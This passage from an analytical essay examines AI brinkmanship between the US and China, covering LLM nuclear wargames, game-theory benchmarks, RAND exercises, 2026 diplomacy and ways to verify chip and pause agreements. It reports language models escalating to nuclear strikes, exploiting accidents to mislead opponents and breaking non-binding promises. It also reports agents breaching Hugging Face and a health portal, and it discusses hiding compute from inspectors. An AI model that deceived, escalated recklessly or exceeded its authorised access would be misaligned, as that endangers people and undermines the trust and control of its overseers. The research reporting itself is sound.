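Both findings could be correct. A nuclear arsenal may add little to threats in general, while a larger arsenal helps against another nuclear state. Kroenig also counted a state as successful even if it only kept what it had, so his results mix deterrence with compellence, which is usually harder.

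His evidence is also thinner than 52 cases would suggest. Each pair of opponents appears twice, once from each side, and a crisis that set several Western states against the Soviet Union produced several pairs. The United States was the stronger side in many of these crises. If it won for other reasons, such as its conventional forces or allies, nuclear superiority would seem to matter more than it did. In the Cuban crisis, for example, the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union but also overwhelming conventional strength around Cuba.

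Sechser and Fuhrmann would emphasize the conventional strength. They argue that a compellent threat works best if the coercer can seize what it is demanding, or can carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for either purpose. A threat to keep racing towards dangerous AI has the same weaknesses, because the coercer cannot seize a rival's restraint and carrying out the threat exposes the coercer to the disaster. By that reasoning, sabotage is the better tool, since it can directly achieve some of what the coercer wants and may do the coercer little harm.

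Kroenig's reasoning gives a coercer more hope, but only if the coercer would suffer less than its rival in the disaster. Being ahead in AI does not give a state that advantage. If a superintelligence escaped its makers and threatened everyone, the leading state would have no larger arsenal or better shelter to protect it.

### AI models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

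One fictional state had 1,944 warheads and a small army, and the other had 347 warheads and a large one. The game went as follows:

1. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move.
2. Each announced an intention and separately chose an action, which did not have to match. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed themselves.
3. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. The models saw descriptions of the options but not their numerical values.
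4. Territory moved towards the side that had chosen the more escalatory action. A lead of five points won the game.
5. Every nuclear-level action carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that pushed it one to three steps further up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one model reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets. In 76 per cent, at least one reached the level at which a state threatens the enemy's cities. The 95 per cent figure probably overstates how often models fired weapons, because it seems to count every action at or above the tactical level, and two of the higher options are threats.

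All-out nuclear attacks happened three times. Gemini chose one deliberately, and GPT-5.2 launched the other two by accident after choosing slightly less extreme actions. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. If each nuclear-level action has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, ten such actions carry a 65 per cent chance of at least one. The models sometimes tried to exploit accidents, for instance by letting the opponent think that an accidental escalation showed a willingness to take risks.

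Eight of the 30 options were concessions, the mildest only symbolic, and no model ever chose one. The most accommodating option they chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they picked 6.9 per cent of the time.

Opponents seldom stepped back even slightly after a threat. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent chose a less escalatory action on its next turn 25 per cent of the time. For actions at the tactical level or above, the paper gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent (4 cases out of 28) in another. Opponents stepped down after 27 per cent of the 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". To tell whether the threats had any effect, one would also need to know how often the models stepped down without being threatened.

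Reputation mattered, but not always as deterrence theorists would expect. Claude usually did what it had announced when its actions stayed low on the escalation ladder, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions went further than it had said. GPT-5.2 earned a reputation for restraint in the longer games, and its opponents exploited that restraint. When two copies of Claude played each other, they had good reason to believe each other's threats, but this did not make them cautious. They reached nuclear-level actions by the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

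### What a deadline does

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory would win. A side won all but one of these by reaching a five-point lead, and half ended well before the deadline. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
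|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than that of the other models. It reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", ordered a limited nuclear strike, and won. Its opponents had often noticed the danger and dismissed it. In another game, just before GPT-5.2 attacked, Gemini predicted that it was bluffing.

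A coercer needs a deadline to make its target decide, but in these games a deadline also gave the losing side a reason to gamble. The same could happen in an AI race if one state expected its rival to reach a decisive strategic advantage within months. That state would have no later chance to recover, and its rival could learn little from its past restraint about what it would do next.

Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories that came with them. The stories differ greatly. In one scenario with a deadline, the instructions say that the side striking first will probably survive and that hesitation means annihilation. In another, they say that defeat would bring the execution of the models' leaders. Models that escalated may have been responding to these warnings more than to the number of turns left. A cleaner test would run each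 story with and without a deadline.

### A game that punished yielding

The scoring may explain much of the refusal to concede. A model that chose a less escalatory action than its opponent lost territory, so yielding always brought it closer to defeat. Escalation, however, brought disaster on both sides only if they chose an all-out attack on the same turn, which ended the game in mutual destruction. Every game had a winner, including those with an all-out nuclear attack.

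Brinkmanship works on a player that would rather concede than face the disaster. In Payne's game, a side did better by winning a nuclear war than by conceding. The models did not see the scoring formula, but they saw the results of every turn and could learn from them what worked. The scenarios also discouraged conceding, and one included a warning that backing down would make allies defect.

The three models behaved very differently under the same rules, so the rules cannot explain everything. Payne suspects that training to please human raters gave GPT-5.2 its restraint, but he cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a similar wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. They conclude that nobody knows where AI escalation comes from.

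It is also unclear how much the models resemble human leaders. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models and national security experts played through the same US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected what they did. Payne suggests the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev.

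He also offers a less comforting explanation, that people may be less restrained than the historical record suggests. Researchers can study only crises that ended without nuclear war. None of the 20 crises on Kroenig's list led to nuclear war, but that is weak evidence of safety. If each had carried a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all 20 would still have been 36 per cent. Even at a 14 per cent risk per crisis, it would have been about 5 per cent.

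Payne himself acknowledges that twenty-one games are too few for firm statistical conclusions about every pattern, and that his scenarios cover only a few kinds of crisis. He also expected newer models to replace the ones he tested, as they now have. His study is most useful as evidence of how easily a change in the situation can undo a model's apparent restraint. It offers little evidence of how often a real leader would yield to a shared danger, because the game did not reward yielding.

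### When a collision is the worst outcome

*GT-HarmBench* comes closer to the structure of brinkmanship. Its 1,535 scenarios include 379 games of chicken, in which both sides do worst if neither gives way. An AI model wrote the scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks, and each of 15 models played both roles. Each game lasted only one round, so the players could not watch the danger grow.

The main measure is how often a model's two choices produced the highest combined payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, this happens when both sides cooperate. In chicken, it usually happens when both give way, although in some scenarios the combined payoff is just as high when only one side does.

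| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 36% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% |

Most of the models that defected heavily in the prisoner's dilemma became much more careful in chicken, where mutual defection meant a catastrophe. Two of them, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, also played in Payne's tournament, where they refused every opportunity to concede. The rules probably explain much of this difference, since giving way in chicken avoids the worst outcome, while in Payne's game it mostly brought defeat closer.

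This gives some support to the idea that a shared disaster can make a player yield, but not that it lets one player coerce the other, because when both swerve, neither wins a concession. The models' choices also depended on how the games were presented. When the researchers added explicit payoffs to the stories in the two games, the share of choices with the best combined outcome fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. An AI adviser may therefore be less careful about a looming catastrophe when it is given a payoff matrix.

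In tests with six AI models, attempts to help the players coordinate in the game of chicken led to more collisions. Without any help, 6 per cent of games ended in a collision. The rate rose to 26 per cent when the players could exchange non-binding messages and to 38 per cent when they had a contract. A model often went straight when it had information that the other would swerve, and both models could do this in the same game.

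The result suggests that governments may not be able to calm an AI race by announcing their own restraint. However, real states would have time to notice that a rival had broken its word, while these players chose once and could not correct the mistake. Across the benchmark's six types of game, a trusted mediator that privately advised each side helped more than any other arrangement, raising the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points.

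### People playing through an AI race

Wargames about AGI with human players have become common. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners. Many use a format called "Day After AGI", in which, according to RAND, players act as the senior committee of the US National Security Council and recommend how the government should respond to a development in advanced AI.

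*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one of these scenarios, "Two Moonshots", in which China launches a crash programme to build AGI and an American company then claims to have built AGI. The players have to judge whether such claims are true before they can decide how to respond. A government facing AI brinkmanship would have the same difficulty.

Sabotage would raise the different problem of knowing whom to blame. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its "Societal Warfare" scenario covers seven two-hour games played between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, a Chinese influence campaign exploits American anger about job losses and AI safety, and escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to distinguish between protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack quickly enough to respond. They also found that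 hostile messages worked because the audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, rather than because the messages were convincing.

If attribution is this slow, the threat to retaliate for covert sabotage will deter less. But the scenario is about social unrest rather than an AI race, and in the "Day After" format the players represent only the American government. Such exercises can therefore show how American officials might react to Chinese pressure, but not whether Chinese leaders would give way to American pressure.

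RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes "Breakwater", a game about the AI race itself. The game explores when one competitor might use cyberattacks, military force or other means to slow the other, either to gain a lead or to keep its rival from reaching AGI first, and what stabilizes or destabilizes the competition as it develops.

RAND also uses Breakwater to study how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect players' behaviour and their tolerance of risk. The effect could go either way. A player who thinks AGI is a year away may see a last chance to act and accept a higher risk of war. One who thinks it is 20 years away has more time to catch up, but may also see more time for a small act of sabotage to produce an advantage. RAND presents its findings as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so the game is better for suggesting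 answers than for testing them. To isolate the effect of timelines, researchers could give several groups the same crisis and tell each group a different date for AGI. Payne's tournament suggests that players take more risks as the end approaches, but his players were machines, and a deadline in the rules is more certain than any forecast of AGI.

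## Are the United States and China doing this now?

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China appears to have publicly used AI brinkmanship. Both governments want to be strong in AI, have acknowledged that it is dangerous, and restrict trade to put pressure on each other. But neither has publicly offered to slow its AI work, or make it safer, in return for a concession, as a government practising brinkmanship would.

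### The American aim of staying ahead

American officials talk about AI as a contest that somebody will win. "Whoever wins SI wins," President Donald Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI of every kind, so an American official who uses the term may mean only today's systems.

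Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, said the same day that the United States was ahead and had to stay there. He called Chinese AI models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. His reasoning resembles the "saviour premium" in Tan's model, where a state hurries because it trusts its own AI more than its rival's. But Bessent made no demand of China in this argument. If he thinks the American lead protects the country, he has little reason to trade it for a Chinese concession.

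Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, when the Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported.

By November Trump sounded more worried. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes him as saying that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. A day earlier, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also told Fox News that he would accept moderate rules, but not if they destroyed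 "trillions of dollars of value".

These remarks are compatible if the guardrails don't affect the pace of development. But they would be a poor way to coerce anyone, because a coercer has to tell its rival what to do and what will happen afterwards, and Trump has said neither.

### Amodei's proposal to pace development

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up, while preserving democracies' lead, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026. He suggested placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

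The proposal is not brinkmanship, because Amodei did not threaten that American companies would go faster if China refused. But China would have to accept second place, a large concession. As in the earlier example of an unequal race, a pause that preserves the leader's advantage gives the weaker state a reason to keep going unless it receives something in return. Access to better chips might be enough for China, but it would narrow the lead Amodei wants to keep.

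Amodei can't commit the American government either, and Trump's position left little room for the plan. Shortly before Xi's visit, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but thought narrower cooperation on its most dangerous risks was possible.

### Chips and minerals

The two governments put pressure on each other over AI mainly through trade. The most advanced American AI chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a step below the company's best. Bessent said Chinese companies have ordered few of them because China is trying to build its own chip industry (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

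Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead.

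China also has leverage. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and other critical minerals to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It could reimpose controls on rare earths too, although an economist quoted in the article warned that this would destroy the trade truce.

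A threat to withhold minerals is ordinary economic coercion. Both sides would lose trade, but the country making the threat would choose that loss and could stop it, whereas in brinkmanship a disaster might strike while both sides wait. The chip controls are closer to denial. They keep computing power from a competitor, and American officials have not named a Chinese concession that would end them. Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, on the grounds that they will no longer be the most advanced by then, not in return for a concession.

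The controls could still change how dangerous the race is. In the decisive race that Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled, with an enmity of 0.9, widening the gap in capability from 0.45 to 0.63 would raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 50 to 70 per cent, because the leader could take more care. But a wider gap would also give China more reason to fear domination and to consider sabotage. The gap may not last, either. Trump has said that if American companies do not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves", though Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind.

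### How Chinese leaders treat the danger

Xi has supported talks about AI risk since at least 2023. That year, American and Chinese officials held their first high-level discussion of the subject in Woodside, California. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi called on both countries to address AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

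Chinese negotiators sounded less concerned in 2024, when the two governments met in Switzerland. They dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. This is the closest any known exchange has come to linking AI risk to a demand. But the Chinese delegates played the danger down, whereas a government practising brinkmanship would have stressed it and offered to reduce it once the controls were gone.

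Jake Sullivan, then President Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Their suspicion is reasonable from their position, because the United States leads in AI and restricts China's access to chips, so a joint slowdown could make the American lead permanent. An American warning about loss of control may therefore look like an attempt to preserve dominance. The two governments still reached one narrow agreement, in Peru in November 2024, to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

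Xi's warnings are hard to interpret because he risks little by making them. They could reflect fear, or an effort to look responsible to other countries. The Chinese Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. This would help China gain influence whether or not its leaders fear superintelligence.

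Chinese officials mostly talk about using AI. *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation*, a commentary in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, urges both countries to move past zero-sum thinking. Its examples are self-driving cars, a robotic kiosk that sells grilled sausages, cheap open-source models and business opportunities for American companies. A commentary written for foreigners is weak evidence of what the leadership intends. But China's effort to make its own chips also suggests that its priorities are economic growth and independence from American suppliers.

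China also has military aims for AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries do. This could make a crisis more dangerous, but it is different from racing to build superintelligence.

If Chinese leaders mainly want to spread AI through the economy and the armed forces, brinkmanship would be difficult for both sides. China would have no reckless superintelligence project that it could offer to slow down. American haste would frighten Chinese leaders into conceding only if they believed superintelligence was close and its makers might lose control of it.

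### What the 2026 incidents changed

In 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and said in September that it would pause training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

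These events are a partial test of Tan's claim that a warning shot would do little to slow the race. The claim held up poorly for the companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work without any guarantee that their rivals would do the same. Tan's own algebra suggests why. A company whose agents break into other people's systems may face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Because its rivals do not share these harms, the harms do not cancel out as those of a shared disaster do.

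His claim held up better for governments. Two months after the Hugging Face break-in, Trump still refused to slow down. In late September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The new chip rule followed in November.

The two governments did open a dialogue on AI, but the incidents were only part of the reason. American and Chinese officials were already discussing an emergency channel in May, before the summer's breaches, because both sides were alarmed by Mythos, a new Anthropic model that people in industry and government saw as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Domestic trouble may have mattered too. KJZZ notes that Trump announced the joint guardrails amid growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

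The test is also mild, because the breaches fell far short of a disaster that would affect both countries. Tan made an exception for events severe enough to bring about new rules, so a worse accident could still change official policy.

### The dialogue and what followed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days earlier, Axios had described a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies (*Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). Four months after the Beijing meeting, the two sides had signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

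The first session took place during trade negotiations in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. At the end of Xi's visit, the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue, with another exchange by the end of November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that their statements nearly match, although the American one calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese one the "AI Dialogue".

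The statements commit the two countries to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, which requires little of either. Neither statement mentions a slower pace. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the resulting working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

An incident channel would be useful mainly after an accident. If an AI agent from one country shut down a hospital in the other, the victim would need to know quickly whether anyone had ordered it. Pauly and McDermott warned that leaders tend to mistake accidents for deliberate attacks. A prompt explanation could prevent retaliation, but it might not convince anyone, since a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident.

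The channel also needs rules that do not yet exist. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. A low threshold could expose weaknesses that a rival might exploit, while a high one could keep a government from hearing about a problem until it had spread.

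Bessent and He also negotiate over tariffs and chips, so they can easily trade progress on AI risk for progress on something else. They could strike a bargain that AI safety specialists would not have the authority to make. But either side might also be tempted to suspend the dialogue when a trade dispute gets worse.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He had earlier suggested they might discuss uncontrollable AI agents and how to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from using AI to get cyber and biological weapons. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military operations. No written statement from the talks included this understanding.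 Neither side has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Bessent added that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but it is unclear whether the second session of the dialogue took place by the end of November. Trump has said he will see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

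The May talks and the September dialogue were real changes. In the spring, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, had told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers gave "almost no support" to formal discussions with China on governing AI. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

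### Is there a finish line?

Sceptics of the slogan "whoever wins SI wins" object that the United States and China are not really in a race, because nobody will ever win outright. In their view, companies will keep releasing better models, and competitors will keep copying or overtaking them. They also argue that a country can benefit from AI without building the most advanced system first, just as it can benefit from electricity without inventing the generator.

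American policy does not entirely fit the idea that the AI race has a finish line, either. If Trump expected a decisive victory within two or three years, he would have no reason to discuss which chips China might buy at the end of that period. His remark makes more sense if he expects a long commercial rivalry.

If the sceptics are right that a winner's lead would soon disappear, winning is worth less. In the earlier example from the LessWrong model, the race becomes a stag hunt when the risk of disaster reaches 10 per cent. If winning were worth a fifth as much, that threshold would fall to about 2.2 per cent. A government that believed the sceptics would therefore want joint restraint at a much lower level of danger, and it would have less to fear from a rival that cheated.

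Sceptics also argue that AI companies benefit from saying there is a race. An AI developer that presents itself as the country's best defence against China has a strong argument against regulation and for government help with data centres. Bessent has adopted this reasoning as policy. Trump's concern for "trillions of dollars of value" suggests that investors' interests also influence him.

The companies have different interests, however. Chip makers gain from selling to both sides, and Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, favoured sales to China. Model developers gain when Chinese competitors lack chips. A slowdown could also favour companies that are already ahead, so Amodei could be suspected of self-interest in his proposal too. But an argument can be true even if the people making it profit from it.

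The sceptics are probably right that a permanent victory is less certain than American officials imply. But a race can be dangerous even if nobody can win it permanently, because officials who expect the winner to take everything will accept risks that would make no sense in an ordinary commercial competition.

### A dangerous race

The record is best described as a dangerous race alongside an ordinary trade dispute. American officials want to stay ahead, and a Chinese concession probably wouldn't change their policy much. The danger is a by-product of that policy. Chinese officials use minerals and the threat of countermeasures to resist chip controls, but they have not threatened to build something unsafe. In Shenzhen, Xi said the two sides should not let disagreements escalate when they could not settle them immediately, whereas a leader who wanted to exploit a growing risk would be more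 likely to let them escalate.

This judgement rests on what the two governments have said and done in public. An official could have made a threat in private, and after the Cuban missile crisis the American and Soviet governments hid the most important part of their bargain for years. But a private threat would overturn the judgement only if the government that made it had also increased the danger on purpose. Commercial competition and the wish to lead already explain the speed of American AI development without any such intent.

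The danger has influenced both governments even without a threat. Alarm about Mythos helped bring the Trump administration into talks in which it had earlier shown little interest. Nobody had built or released the model to get those talks, but an official could notice that alarm had helped bring them about. Brinkmanship might first appear as a small change to a familiar offer. A government that now proposes safety talks and separately complains about chip controls could announce that its laboratories will skip safety tests until the controls are lifted.

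## How could the two sides step back?

The two sides could slow down together, in steps small enough that neither loses much if the other cheats. How they could agree to this depends on why they are racing. A state may fear that its rival will keep going or will later dominate it, or it may misread what the rival is doing. If one side is racing to coerce the other, it may learn from a settlement that recklessness works.

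### Checking that the other side has slowed down

A state that fears its rival will keep racing has reason to race too, even if both would rather stop. Verification, or checking that a state is keeping an agreement, could reduce that fear. Most proposals focus on AI chips, because training the largest models takes thousands of them and few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into monitoring chips in declared data centres, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips.

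They consider the monitoring and tracking technically feasible. If inspectors couldn't tell what a declared data centre was doing, its operator could switch it off. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, so inspectors would have few factories to watch. Finding hidden chips is harder, especially at small sites. The table gives each site's size as the equivalent number of H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip.

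| Size of site | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s (about 10 megawatts) | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 H100s | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One automated search of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Deliberately hidden sites would be harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They estimate that around a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips might still be unaccounted for after a thorough search of ownership records. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one possible hiding place, although it is unclear whether anyone could train a leading model underwater.

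*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Governments could use three of them, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services, with little preparation. The other three use security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. A determined state could probably get around these technical methods until engineers develop them much further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology. An agreement made soon would therefore depend on both governments letting foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable facilities.

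### Research that needs only a few chips

Research progress inside a laboratory is hard to detect because a better way of building AI may leave almost no physical trace. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that about half the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A state could therefore stop its large training runs, pass every inspection of its big data centres, and still learn how to build more capable AI with the same chips.

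Such a state would probably need more chips eventually, since many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale. Scher suggests that inspectors review the training code used on monitored clusters and look for unfamiliar methods, which might come from secret research.

People could also expose a secret project. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter to progress in advanced AI, and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective of 28 possible mechanisms against secret projects. Governments could offer informants money, as the American financial regulator does, or asylum for their families. But once AI systems can do most AI research, a secret project will need chips and hardly any human experts, so fewer people could inform on it.

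*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China start by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and what their unreleased systems can do. This would help each judge whether the other was close to something dangerous, and would be a first step towards verification. However, a government could easily leave out its most capable system, and its rival would have trouble noticing.

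### Why a pause gets harder to police

Inspectors do not need to catch every violation. They need to catch enough of them, early enough, to make cheating a bad bet. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause AI development, either of which may secretly restart. If one catches the other in time, it restarts too and they are back in an open race. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0 and successful cheating 3.2. If *q* is the probability of being caught in time, a country should keep to the pause when

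2.5 ≥ *q* × 1.0 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2

so *q* has to be at least about 32 per cent. That is an encouragingly low figure, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. A government that expected to lose its independence if its rival succeeded would want much better odds.

The time available for catching a cheat also shrinks as the pause goes on, because in Gan's model countries keep acquiring chips, which lets a cheat close the same gap faster. A country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader if it cheated at once, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. Quicker detection costs more, and each country will pay only a limited amount for it. With the assumed costs, the agreement can last 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it can last 31.8 months, but if monitoring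 costs twice as much, the countries cannot reach an agreement.

Gan compares these results with Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause for five years. By Gan's numbers, the pause would fail long before it was due to end. Limiting the number of chips as well would slow the clock, because growing computing power drives it. Gan also assumes that being overtaken, even briefly, is a serious strategic loss. In Gan's example, a leader that waited out a three-year pause would still finish first, so the clock matters only if a rival could do lasting harm with a temporary lead.

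The risk also depends on what happens after the pause. A two-year joint pause, with safety research continuing throughout, leaves a 7 per cent probability of catastrophe if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's project, but 79 per cent if the other country instead completes its own project.

### Sharing the gains from AI

Even perfect verification would not remove the fear of domination, because a leader that keeps its advantage through a pause can use it afterwards. The leader could offer its rival a share of the benefits, such as new medicines or access to its best models. An article in Lawfare points out that one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it, so the leader could share a model at almost no expense. But sharing it would also mean giving up the lead it has been racing for.

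A rival may also want more than benefits. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that if the United States wants another state to give up something as important as its advanced AI programme, it may have to share power, including technology and national security capabilities. What the laggard demands will depend on its chances in the race. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that states' incentives to sign may depend heavily on the gap between the leader and its closest competitor. The gap also matters in Stafford and Trager's model, where the leader shares knowledge in exchange for restraint.

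The rival also has to believe that the leader will share the gains. If the leader promises 40 per cent of them and the rival sees only a one-in-four chance of receiving that share, the promise is worth 10 per cent of the gains to the rival.

### What would bind the winner?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a promise as binding if breaking it would be impossible or very damaging to the state that made it. Private diplomatic assurances do not meet that standard. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls them cheap talk and warns that they may be a poor guide to how a state will behave once it has overwhelming power. It expresses hope that several imperfect measures together might be enough.

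One way to hold the winner to its promise is to leave it vulnerable. In his essay for Perry World House and RAND, Mueller observes that this reassures a rival only if the rival expects to be able to inflict enough punishment later. Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. If so, the rival could punish the winner with nuclear weapons, but it would also have less to fear from the winner. If not, the rival would badly need the promise and have no way to enforce it.

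Another way to step back is to make sure that neither side wins. A commentary published by LawAI proposes a joint American and Chinese laboratory that would build one base model and adapt it into a version for each country. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running AI roughly equally, because a country with 10,000 times less computing power could run 10,000 times fewer copies of the same model. Neither country would have to trust a dominant winner. But the United States would have to give up its advantage in chips, and each country would worry that the other had a second, secret laboratory, which would bring back all the problems of verification.

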